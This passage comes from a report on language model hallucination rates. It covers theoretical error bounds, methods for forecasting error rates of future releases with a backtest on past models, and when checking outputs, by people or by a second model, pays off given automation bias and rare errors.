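The table applies this to birthday questions when the model knows 80% of the answers and a guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

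| Questions attempted | Highest share right | Lowest share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1% | 19.9% |
| 90% | 80.0% | 10.0% |
| 80% | 80% | 0% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

The model in the third row loses almost no correct answers by abstaining on the last 20% of questions. Real models do worse because they can't identify exactly which of their answers are correct. Even so, abstention accounts for the large drop in wrong answers from o4-mini to gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA.

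OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know". If the database were correct, the system would never hallucinate, so OpenAI calls hallucinations inevitable only for base models. Such a system does not meet the calibration condition. For a model that always abstains, δ is large enough to cancel the floor.

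The theorems also assume that everything the model knows comes from its training examples, which is no longer true when it can search. A birthday that appeared once or never in training may be easy to find online. In the formula above, search raises the share known and therefore the possible coverage. OpenAI cautions that search doesn't help with miscounted letters, and that a model may still guess when a search finds nothing.

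Post-training can change calibration. Both papers on singletons reprint a chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities on a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, and much less closely afterwards. The chart is only indirect evidence about the calibration in the theorems, which concerns the frequency of whole statements rather than choices between four options.

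Losing calibration does not reduce errors by itself. In *Innovation*, Das and Srivastava (2026) drop the assumption of calibration and consider only how often a model produces statements that were not in its training data. If the model can't distinguish unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, and falsehoods vastly outnumber truths, most of those statements must be false. For birthdays, at least 99.7% of them are expected to be false, however well the model is calibrated.

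Post-training therefore helps only if it replaces unseen claims with known facts or abstentions. If a base model makes unseen birthday claims 20% of the time and post-training replaces three quarters of them with "I don't know", the error rate falls to about 5%. If post-training only changes which dates the model invents, the rate stays at about 20%.

A model can lose calibration in the theorems' sense and still state its confidence accurately. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" about every birthday missing from its training text no longer matches the frequencies in that text, but it gives users a better guide to what it knows. An institution that wants fewer errors therefore has no reason to accept poorly judged confidence.

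### Comparing the limits with measured rates

No error rate in the tests described so far contradicts these theorems. Gemini 4 Carbon's very low share of wrong answers on AA-Omniscience is compatible with them because the model leaves so many questions without a full answer. Low error rates with search are also compatible with them, because the model can use more than its training data. And no finite test could contradict a proof that a model errs somewhere among infinitely many questions.

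To challenge the singleton bound, a researcher would need a base model with a known singleton rate, low measured miscalibration and an error rate far below the bound. Commercial developers rarely release their training data. Even with the data, the researcher would have to recognise every rewording of the same fact to count singletons, and allow for the duplicates that developers remove before training. Kalai and Vempala also warn that their kind of calibration may be impractical to measure, because a model can state one fact in enormously many ways.

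So far, tests have used very simple models. Das and Srivastava used 2,350 short customer reviews to train programs that predict each word from the one to six words before it. The share of the output that was new closely tracked the share that judges marked as wrong. But the judges, who included people and four language models, decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether it was true. The experiment supports the general idea but doesn't show that the relationship holds for a modern chatbot.

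None of the theorems gives a usable error floor for a deployed system. The singleton bound comes closest, but it applies to one kind of fact in a base model, and an outsider can't measure its inputs. It is also only a lower limit, and because the proofs assume error-free training data and an unchanging world, a real base model's error rate may be much higher. A 20% singleton rate for birthdays is no reason to expect 20% errors in a product that can search and abstain, and such a product could still make errors if the rate were zero.

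The Good-Turing estimate is useful in its own right because it works on any random sample. Suppose an institution has a log of 5,000 questions that staff have asked an assistant, and 1,000 of them concern a topic that appears only once in the log. If the pattern of questions stays the same, about 20% of future questions will concern topics that are not in the log. This is the share of the assistant's future work that a test built from the log would miss, not an error rate.

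## Extrapolating error rates to future releases

An institution that signs a two-year contract or plans next year's staffing will use models that nobody has released yet, so it needs a forecast of their error rate. The theorems can't provide one, because none gives a usable lower bound for a deployed system. The forecast has to be based on past releases and on research into what causes the errors.

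### A forecasting procedure

The share of wrong answers depends on how much a model knows and how often it guesses when it doesn't know. The two change for different reasons, so it is better to forecast them separately.

1. Fix the target by naming the rate, the task, the tier of model and the date. "The wrong-answer share on our 500 benefits questions, for the standard paid version, in December 2027" is a target. "Hallucinations" is not.
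2. Collect past results from comparable tests, with the date of each.
3. Forecast accuracy, as a range.
4. Forecast the hallucination rate, also as a range, assuming that the developer keeps its current policy on guessing.
5. Combine them: wrong-answer share = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.
6. Widen the range to allow for a change in that policy.
7. Try the whole method on releases that are already out.

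Suppose a model has an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 80%, so it answers 32% of questions wrongly (0.40 × 0.80). Next year's forecast is an accuracy of 70% to 80% and, if the developer's policy stays the same, a hallucination rate of 75% to 85%. The model would then answer between 15% (0.20 × 0.75) and about 26% (0.30 × 0.85) of questions wrongly. If the developer might instead train the model to abstain, the hallucination rate could be 10%, which lowers the bottom of the range to 2%. A range of 2% to 26% is hard to plan with, so it is more useful to report a separate forecast for each policy and say how likely each policy seems.

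Multiplying the extremes also makes the range a little too wide, since accuracy and the hallucination rate are unlikely to both hit their worst values. A more exact method is to draw several thousand pairs from the two forecasts, multiply each pair, and drop the lowest and highest 5% of the results. The pairs should reflect that a model which abstains more usually loses some accuracy.

### Choosing a curve

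Three curves are in common use. In each, p is the error rate, t is the number of releases since the first, and r is the factor by which some quantity shrinks at each release.

- Constant proportional decline: p = p₀ × r^t
- A straight line in log-odds: ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × t
- Decline to a floor f: p = f + (p₀ − f) × r^t

The first two are almost the same at low error rates, where p / (1 − p) is close to p. The log-odds line is better for extrapolating accuracy or high error rates, because it stays between 0% and 100%.

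The curves in the table are based on an invented series of error rates from five releases: 20%, 14%, 10.4%, 8.2% and 6.9%. The first three curves pass through the first and last points. The fourth has a floor of 5%, and the excess over the floor shrinks by 40% at each release.

| Curve | Second release | Third release | Fourth release | Four releases after the fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented series | 14.0% | 10.4% | 8.2% | – |
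| Constant proportional decline | 15.3% | 11.7% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 15.6% | 12.0% | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Decline to a 3% floor | 14.8% | 11.1% | 8.6% | 3.9% |
| Decline to a 5% floor | 14.0% | 10.4% | 8.2% | 5.3% |

Over four releases, the error rate fell from 20% to 6.9%, which is 34.5% of its starting value. The proportional forecast applies the same ratio to 6.9%, giving a forecast of 2.4%.

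Five error rates can't settle which curve is right if each comes from a test of 1,000 questions. The curve with the 5% floor fits best, and the falls get smaller (30%, 26%, 21% and then 16%). But the proportional curve never misses by more than 1.4 percentage points, and the margins of error on the middle three rates are about 1.7 to 2.2 percentage points. The true change behind the last fall of 16% could be anything from a fall of 38% to a rise of 14%.

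The choice of curve still matters, because the proportional curve gives about 240 errors in 10,000 answers and the curve with the 5% floor gives about 530. An office that plans to stop checking every answer once the error rate drops below 3% could do so within four releases if the proportional curve is right, but never if the other is. The curves differ by 0.9 percentage points at the next release and 1.6 at the one after, so a 1,000-question test could only begin to distinguish them at the second new release. Until then, the office should have a plan for each.

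The best evidence for a floor usually comes from outside the series. A tester can check 50 of the latest model's errors by hand. If 20 turn out to be faulty questions or grader mistakes, then 40% of a 6.9% error rate, or about 2.8 points, will remain however good the next model is. This floor applies only to the measured rate. Real errors can also have a floor, for example when some of the questions have no reliable source.

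### What drives accuracy

Models with more parameters (adjustable values) answer more accurately from memory. Much of the research concerns rare facts, where models differ most. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) found that accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant training documents rose linearly with the logarithm of model size in the BLOOM family of models. If that trend continued, a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match human accuracy. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (2024) estimated that memorising every fact in Wikidata, a public database, would take a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

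Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity to measure the same relationship in 93 open models, whose sizes are public. Overall, each tenfold increase in size added about 15.9 percentage points of accuracy, so a doubling adds about 4.8. Even when a model's size is known exactly, its accuracy can be expected to scatter by roughly 8 points either side of the fitted line. A tenfold increase added 7 points at the easiest level, 30 in the middle and 2 at the hardest.

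Li also tested whether newer models have better factual recall than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). If factual knowledge had improved as fast as reasoning, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. A forecaster who expects a cheap model to stay the same size should therefore expect little improvement in its factual recall, at most about 4 points a year.

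A second study separates the effect of size from that of rarity. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for academic references on 24 topics, without search, and scored each reference from 0 to 1 for being real, correctly described and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the best fit was

log-odds of the score = 1.48 × log₁₀(P) + 0.46 × log₁₀(S) − 5.19

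where P is the size in billions of parameters and S is the number of academic works on the topic. Dividing the first coefficient by the second shows that a model ten times as large should do equally well on topics about 1,600 times rarer. Size and rarity explain 60% of the variation in scores, which leaves plenty for training data and methods.

The average can therefore hide uneven progress. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, the subject of about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, the subject of 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach 0.90 on the rarer topic. The coefficients above give about 33 trillion, so the estimate is reliable only to within an order of magnitude. An institution with specialised questions should forecast from its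 own results on rare topics, because a published average will improve sooner than scores on those topics.

Size is only part of the explanation, though. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test whether models fail because they never stored a fact or because they can't retrieve it. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it. It counted as known only if the model also answered four differently worded questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. The leading models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them directly, and 11% to 12% even when they could reason first.

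If so, better training or more reasoning could raise accuracy without a larger model. Li found a much smaller benefit from reasoning, about 2 points on average. The two studies' results probably differ because Wikipedia facts are fairly prominent, while many of Li's questions concern little-known researchers and places that a model may never have stored. A forecast should leave room for quick gains from better recall of common facts, but model size is the safer guide for obscure ones.

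Forecasters also can't assume that a trend on one test will hold on another. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, accuracy rose by 24 points on AA-Omniscience but by only 4 on Li's test.

### What drives abstention and errors with search

No comparable scaling law exists for abstention, because it depends on how developers train their models and on what the tests reward. In Li's results, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of the questions at one of the harder levels, and its successor, Sonnet 4, declined 85%. Overall accuracy fell from 72.6% to 51.1%. A forecaster looking only at accuracy could mistake this for a large loss of knowledge. On the hardest three levels, GPT-4.1's hallucination rate was 98% to 99%, while the small GPT-5 models' rates were 3% to 4%.

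Past jumps are the best guide to how much to widen the range. Across the eight steps between successive OpenAI models on Omniscience, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, the hallucination rate changed by more than 20 points four times, twice up and twice down. Future models are more likely to abstain more often if the developer has said it is training them to admit uncertainty, or if customers have begun to choose models by net score, but a reversal is still possible in either case.

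Work with search or supplied documents needs its own forecast. In the 2022 study of rare facts, models given the relevant background text did not struggle with questions about rare facts, so a model's memory matters much less for this work. The forecast should cover failed searches, misread sources and the model's behaviour after a search fails. A larger model might misread fewer sources, but it still can't open a paper behind a paywall. If most of an institution's errors come from failed searches, access to a better database could lower its error rate more than the next release will.

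### Date, computing power or general ability

The number of releases is a poor horizontal axis for a trend line because releases come at irregular intervals. OpenAI's models on Omniscience came out one to four months apart, so "four releases later" could mean from a few months to more than a year.

Release date is a convenient predictor of error rates because it is public for every model. It doesn't itself reduce errors, but it tracks increases in computing power and data and improvements in training methods, so it is useful while those continue at a similar pace. The amount of computing used in training is closer to a cause, but companies rarely publish that or model size for their leading models. Li estimates the sizes of closed models from their factual accuracy, so using those estimates to forecast accuracy would be circular.

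A third option is to predict from general ability. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of predicting the best models' scores, using 38 models and six tests of skills such as reasoning and mathematics. Predicting a test score directly from release date gave a typical error of 12.5 points, and predicting it directly from computing power gave 11.9. Predicting a general index from the release date, and then the test score from the index, cut the error to 8.2 points. The index was the single number that best summarised a model's results on the other tests.

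This two-step method may work for accuracy, but it is a bad way to forecast the hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b ranked high on general ability but did poorly on Omniscience because they often guessed. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model with a lower general ranking, did well. It is sensible to forecast accuracy from date or general ability, and abstention from the developer's recent behaviour.

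### Testing the method on past releases

A backtest shows how well a forecasting method would have worked on past releases. The forecaster puts the releases in date order, hides all but the first few, and predicts a range for the next release's error rate. The forecaster then reveals the actual rate, adds it to the known data, and repeats the process for each remaining release. If the method gives 90% ranges, about nine in ten of the actual rates should fall inside them.

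The table does this for OpenAI's models on Omniscience, starting with the two versions of GPT-4o and o1 as known data. The predicted accuracy is the latest score plus the average gain per release so far, and the predicted hallucination rate is the average of all earlier rates. The range for the wrong-answer share combines the predicted accuracy with the lowest and highest hallucination rates up to then.

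| Hidden release | Accuracy, predicted / actual | Hallucination rate, predicted / actual | Wrong-answer share, predicted range | Wrong-answer share, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41% / 38% | 55% / 87% | 22–41% | 54% |
| GPT-5 | 43% / 41% | 63% / 83% | 22–50% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% / 38% | 67% / 52% | 21–48% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% / 44% | 65% / 80% | 22–52% | 45% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 47% / 52% | 67% / 88% | 20–46% | 42% |
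| GPT-5.5 | 56% / 57% | 69% / 86% | 17–39% | 37% |

The accuracy forecasts missed by about 3 points on average, and the hallucination rate forecasts by 20. Nearly all the uncertainty is therefore about how often a model will decline to answer. Results fell within the forecast range for five of the six releases. The exception was o3, which guessed more than any model before it. A range based on past behaviour can fail when a developer does something new.

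The ranges are also more than 20 points wide in most rows. The central forecast missed the wrong-answer share by about 10 points on average, no better than simply assuming no change from the previous release, which missed by 9. Assuming that the latest proportional change would repeat was the worst of the three methods, missing by 15.

Six forecasts are too few to prove that a range is reliable. A range that holds only 60% of the time would still have about a 23% chance of being right in at least five of six forecasts. This rule was also devised after the results were known, which tends to make a method look more accurate than it is. Pooling releases from several companies gives more forecasts, but it also brings in bigger policy changes, such as Google's move from a hallucination rate of about 90% to 4% within a year.

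Larger backtests suggest how far a trend can be trusted. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-shaped curves to open models from one period, marking the score that 98% of models trained with a given amount of computing power should not exceed. It then measured the share of models from the next period that stayed below the curve. On four of six tests, including a broad test of knowledge, that share was within 2 percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, later models scored above the curve more often than predicted. A more flexible curve did slightly worse on later models than the simple one, which is a good reason not to add bends to a curve to fit past data.

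Forecasts also tend to become less reliable the further they extrapolate. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) predicted a model's results from those of models trained with less computing power, and the forecasts were useful only when the smaller training runs had used at least about a hundredth as much. For error rates, a cautious rule is to forecast no further ahead than the method has passed a backtest. If a method has been tested only one release ahead, there is little evidence that it can forecast four releases ahead.

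### How earlier predictions turned out

Company leaders and investors began predicting the end of hallucinations soon after ChatGPT appeared. *AI gets accurate* (Crovitz) records a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, and one by Crovitz himself. *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman and the linguist Emily Bender. Fortune (2024) reports a forecast by Raza Habib, head of the start-up Humanloop. *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (The Star, 2025) gives the AI critic Gary Marcus's account of a bet offered by the investor Reid Hoffman.

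| Forecaster | Prediction | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman, 2023 | Hallucinations gone in three months | 2023 or early 2024 | Wrong |
| Suleyman, June 2023 | "Largely eliminated by 2025" | Start or end of 2025 | Wrong in the ordinary sense |
| Altman, June 2023 | A "much, much better place", and no longer a topic | About June 2025 | First part too vague, second part wrong |
| Crovitz, for 2024 | Models "begin to stop" making things up | End of 2024 | Too vague |
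| Habib, April 2024 | Solved within a year | April 2025 | Wrong |
| Bender, August 2023 | "This isn't fixable" | None | Holds so far, but hard to refute |
| Bender, August 2023 | Remaining errors will be harder to notice | None | Largely right |

Whether Suleyman's prediction came true depends on what he meant by "largely eliminated". Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against him and reported that Suleyman had defined it as still being wrong 20% of the time, which few people would call largely eliminated. In December 2024 BBC journalists found significant inaccuracies in 31% of chatbots' answers about the news, so the prediction failed even on that definition if the deadline was the start of 2025. By August 2025 it had come true for one kind of use, as gpt-5-thinking with browsing on made a major error in 4.8% of its responses to ordinary ChatGPT prompts. Without search, the same model got 40%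 of SimpleQA's questions wrong, twice the rate his definition allowed.

Habib's deadline fell in the month OpenAI released o3, which had twice o1's error rate on questions about public figures. His reasoning has held up better than his timing. He argued that models are already well calibrated before developers train them on human preferences, so developers could preserve that calibration. The steep fall in Google's hallucination rates is consistent with this, though it came later than he expected.

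The sceptics did better, partly because their predictions were less specific. "This isn't fixable" has no deadline or error rate, and a single false answer is enough to support it. It would also have been a poor guide to planning, since nothing in it suggested that errors with search could fall as far as they did. Bender's other prediction, that the remaining failures would be obscure and hard for readers to spot, was more useful. It fits well with the shift in court filings from invented cases towards false quotations and misused real cases.

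Published forecasts from 2025 and 2026 that give a factual error rate, a test and a date are hard to find. Marcus predicts that "pure" language models will still hallucinate in 2029, according to *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*, a page on the play-money betting site Manifold. "Pure" excludes products that search, which are the ones most institutions will use.

On the same site, Manifold, the market *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2025?* stood at 8% in November 2025, and *Will LLM hallucinations be a fixed problem by the end of 2028?* stood at 40% in February 2026. These odds are hard to use because a model could easily meet the conditions for both yes and no. The markets' creator said that a credible report of a 95% reduction could count as a fix, but also that the answer would be no if he could copy a prompt and get a hallucination.

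One trader suggested a clearer standard of no more than about 3% wrong answers on SimpleQA while attempting more than half the questions. Gemini 4 Carbon may already do about that well on Omniscience, where it gets roughly 2% wrong and attempts between 47% and 67%, but it would still fail the copied-prompt condition. Pimpale and colleagues' forecast for coding agents is an example of one that can be scored. In February 2025 they predicted that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Verified with a simple set-up and 87% with the best available one.

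## How much checking a given error rate justifies

An institution that has measured or forecast an error rate still has to decide which outputs to check. That decision depends on how much harm an error would do, how much time and money a check takes, and how many errors the check catches. A 1% error rate can therefore be negligible in one task and far too high in another.

### The break-even error rate

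Let p be the share of outputs that contain an error, L the loss if an error gets through, c the cost of checking one output, and d the detection rate, which is the share of errors that the check catches. A check prevents a loss only if the output contains an error and the checker catches it, so on average it saves p × d × L. Checking pays when

p × d × L > c, that is, when p > c / (d × L)

Checking saves money when the error rate is above the break-even rate, which is the cost of a check divided by the product of the share of errors it catches and the cost of an error. If a check costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, and an error costs $500, the break-even rate is 2 / (0.8 × 500), or 0.5%. If an error costs $50,000, the break-even rate is 0.005%, or one output in 20,000.

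Suppose 0.1% of a model's outputs contain errors. In the $500 task, a check saves 40 cents on average and costs $2, so staff can use the output unchecked. In the $50,000 task, the same check saves $40 on average, so staff should check every output.

The cost of a check, c, should include false alarms. If reading an output costs $1.50, and checkers wrongly question 5% of outputs at a cost of $10 per false alarm, c is $2. The same rule shows whether a more thorough check is worth paying for. Suppose 2% of outputs contain an error, and spending another $5 per output raises the detection rate from 40% to 80%. If an error costs $500, the extra checking saves an average of $4 per output, which is less than the $5 spent. If an error costs $50,000, it saves $400 and is worth paying for.

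### Losses that an average hides

The rule compares averages, which makes sense for an institution that handles thousands of outputs and can absorb any single loss. It is a poor guide when one error could kill a patient or bankrupt a company. In those cases the chance of even one error getting through matters more. For N outputs with independent errors, it is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))^N

If a model has an error rate of 0.01% and produces 10,000 outputs a year, the chance that at least one error gets through in a year is 63% without checks and 18% with checks that catch 80% of errors. Checks would have to catch about 99% of errors to bring that chance below 1%. If no check is that good, the institution can try to make the actions it takes on the outputs reversible, for example by holding each payment for a day before releasing it.

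Most of a model's errors can also fall in a small group of cases, which an average error rate doesn't show. Suppose a model makes 30 errors in 10,000 outputs, and 24 of them are in the 500 outputs on unusual cases. The overall error rate is 0.3%, below the 0.5% break-even rate for a $500 loss, but the rate for unusual cases is 4.8%.

| Outputs checked | Cost of checks | Losses prevented | Net saving |
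|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| All 10,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 | −$8,000 |
| The 500 unusual cases | $1,000 | $9,600 | $8,600 |

Errors can also coincide across users. Suppose 1,000 offices ask the same model the same question, and it gets such questions wrong 0.1% of the time. If the offices' errors were independent, about one office would get a wrong answer to each question. If they all get the same answer, usually none is wrong, but on one question in a thousand they all are. The average number of errors is the same, but an insurer would have to pay every claim at once, and no office could discover the error by asking another. But one check can protect every office. If the error would cost each office $500, the total loss is $500,000, and the break-even error rate for a single shared check falls to 0.0005%. Standard answers that many people will reuse are therefore worth checking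 even when the model is very reliable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75^20). When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The models may have correctly agreed that some of these applicants were unsuitable. But an applicant whom one model misjudged was less likely to be judged fairly by other employers.

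### Checking one model with another

Checking a model's answers with a second model is inexpensive, but the second may make the same mistakes as the first. Kim and colleagues examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. On a leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when the more accurate models came from different companies. This suggests that the problem may grow as models improve. Some of the agreement may come from faulty answer keys, because two models that give the correct answer appear to share an error when the key is wrong.

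*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the vote gave no way to tell which one.

Models' errors also overlap outside multiple-choice tests. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

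A second model would miss a smaller share of errors than these figures suggest, because it may correctly answer some of the questions that the first got wrong. Suppose it gets half of those questions wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the first model on 60% of that half. If staff look into every disagreement, 30% of the first model's errors still get through, so d is 70%. If the second model instead got only 10% of those questions wrong, and chose at random among three wrong options each time, about 3% would get through and d would be 97%.

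A second model is a better checker when it has the source document than when it answers from memory, because the two models may have learned the same falsehood. It can still misread the document, so an institution should measure what share of real errors it catches before relying on it.

### The person who would otherwise do the work

The usual alternative to a model is a person, who costs more and also makes mistakes. Let w be the cost of having a person do the task and h the person's error rate. Ignoring the price of the model, using it with a check is cheaper when

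c + p(1 − d)L < w + hL

Suppose the model gets 5% of outputs wrong and a $2 check catches 80% of those errors. A person charges $40 and gets 0.5% wrong. The table gives the average cost per output, including losses from errors.

| Loss per error | Model, unchecked | Model, checked | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $25 | $7 | $42.50 |
| $50,000 | $2,500 | $502 | $290 |

With these figures, the checked model is the better choice when an error costs less than $7,600, and the person is better above that.

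People often do worse than their employers assume, so h needs measuring on the same task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) asked members of the public to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and let them search the web. Participants were right 68.9% of the time without AI help and 72.3% when they could see GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. Following GPT-4o alone would have given 73.3%. Professional fact-checkers might have done better, but models have also improved. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, even the best combination of people and AI would barely beat the model alone on this task.

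Doctors had a similar result in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024). According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored a median of 74% on written cases with conventional resources and 76% when they also had a language model, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the group with conventional resources. However, written cases favour the model because someone has already examined the patient and decided which facts to include.

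The comparison also depends on who would do the work. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that models were about as accurate as doctors at diagnosing rare blood diseases. Seeing a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists.

Checking can make results worse if people overrule correct answers. Suppose a model gets 1% of outputs wrong, and a checker fixes 80% of the errors but spoils 1% of the correct outputs. In 10,000 outputs, the checker fixes 80 errors and adds 99. Participants in the fact-checking experiment would have done better to accept GPT-4o's answer when it was confident.

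### When people accept wrong advice

The break-even rule treats the detection rate as fixed, but a person may catch a smaller share of errors as a model gets better. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

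Training does not remove the tendency to accept wrong advice from AI. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. Half received sound advice, and the other half received advice with serious errors inserted. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, reports that the errors were in three of the six cases and that average scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice. It attributes the drop to exposure to AI, but both groups could use AI. Some of the gap may reflect how much the sound advice helped, so the trial doesn't show that the doctors would have done better without GPT-4o.

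An older experiment allows a more direct comparison, because the same radiologists judged mammograms with right and wrong suggestions. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

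Programmers also miss errors that nothing draws attention to. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some of the faults passed the automatic checks supplied with the task, although the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults, or 39%. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the final code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Staff members' own judgment of whether they have checked carefully enough is therefore weak evidence of their detection rate.

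A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. The programmers fixed the hidden fault in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after one where the checks had failed, but in 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second group is very small, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment from those of other doctors. This is good evidence that people don't simply copy a model, but it does not show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors would have caught.

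### Whether better AI makes people less careful

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people pay less attention when they have better AI. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with strong mathematical skills. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time and some had one that was right about 75% of the time. Both groups knew how accurate their AI was. Other recruiters had no AI or a perfect one. Recruiters with the 85% AI spent less time on each application than those with the 75% AI, and they followed its advice more often.

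Recruiters with the better AI were also less accurate than those with the weaker one on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference was not statistically significant for the interview decision alone. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the better one. The better AI would have scored 85% alone, so Collins argues that the employer should have left the recruiters out. He adds that the cause of the accuracy result is unclear, because the instructions described the better AI in warmer terms as well as giving a higher figure. He also doubts that the result would replicate, since the two descriptions were so similar and the difference was only just statistically significant. The finding on time and attention seems more solid.

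Dell'Acqua's explanation is that people make an effort only when the AI leaves them unsure enough for it to be worthwhile. They apply their own break-even rule, but their costs differ from their employer's. Suppose a check costs a worker $2 of effort, and a missed error costs the worker $20 in lost bonus but the employer $500. If checks catch 80% of errors, the employer wants a check whenever the error rate is above 0.5%, but the worker gains from checking only when it is above 12.5%. As the model's error rate falls from 15% to 5%, a worker who follows these incentives stops checking, even though the employer still wants checks.

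Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain it was true than when it put the chance at 50%. But in that experiment the drop in effort was too small to cancel the benefit of better information, so hiding the AI's estimates would not have helped.

Other evidence suggests that people respond only weakly to a change in the error rate. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that failed on one, three or five of ten diagrams. The participants then bid for the chance to use it, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. Their average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, but at the failure rates they had just seen, using the tool would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. They had to write their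 own prompts, which may have lowered their expectations. Still, the bids fell by only 6 cents when the tool's value fell by 20, so staff's willingness to use a model is a poor measure of its reliability.

### When errors become rare

People also miss more errors when there are few to find. Psychologists have mostly studied this with images, asking people to find a weapon in a suitcase or a letter T among Ls. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, although their ability to tell targets from other items hardly changed. Small studies tended to show larger effects, so the average may be too high. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) point to mind wandering as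 a further cause, after testing 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of trials.

A fall in the detection rate (d) can cancel a fall in the model's error rate (p), because the share of outputs with an uncaught error is p × (1 − d). In the table, the model's error rate halves twice, but the share of errors the checker misses doubles each time. Each row covers 10,000 outputs, assuming each check costs $2 and each error costs $500.

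| Error rate | Detection rate | Errors | Caught | Missed | Average saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 200 | 160 | 40 | $8.00 |
| 1% | 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | $3.00 |
| 0.5% | 20% | 50 | 10 | 40 | $0.50 |

The same 40 errors get through each time. By the last row, the check costs $20,000 and prevents only $5,000 in losses, so the institution should improve it or drop it.

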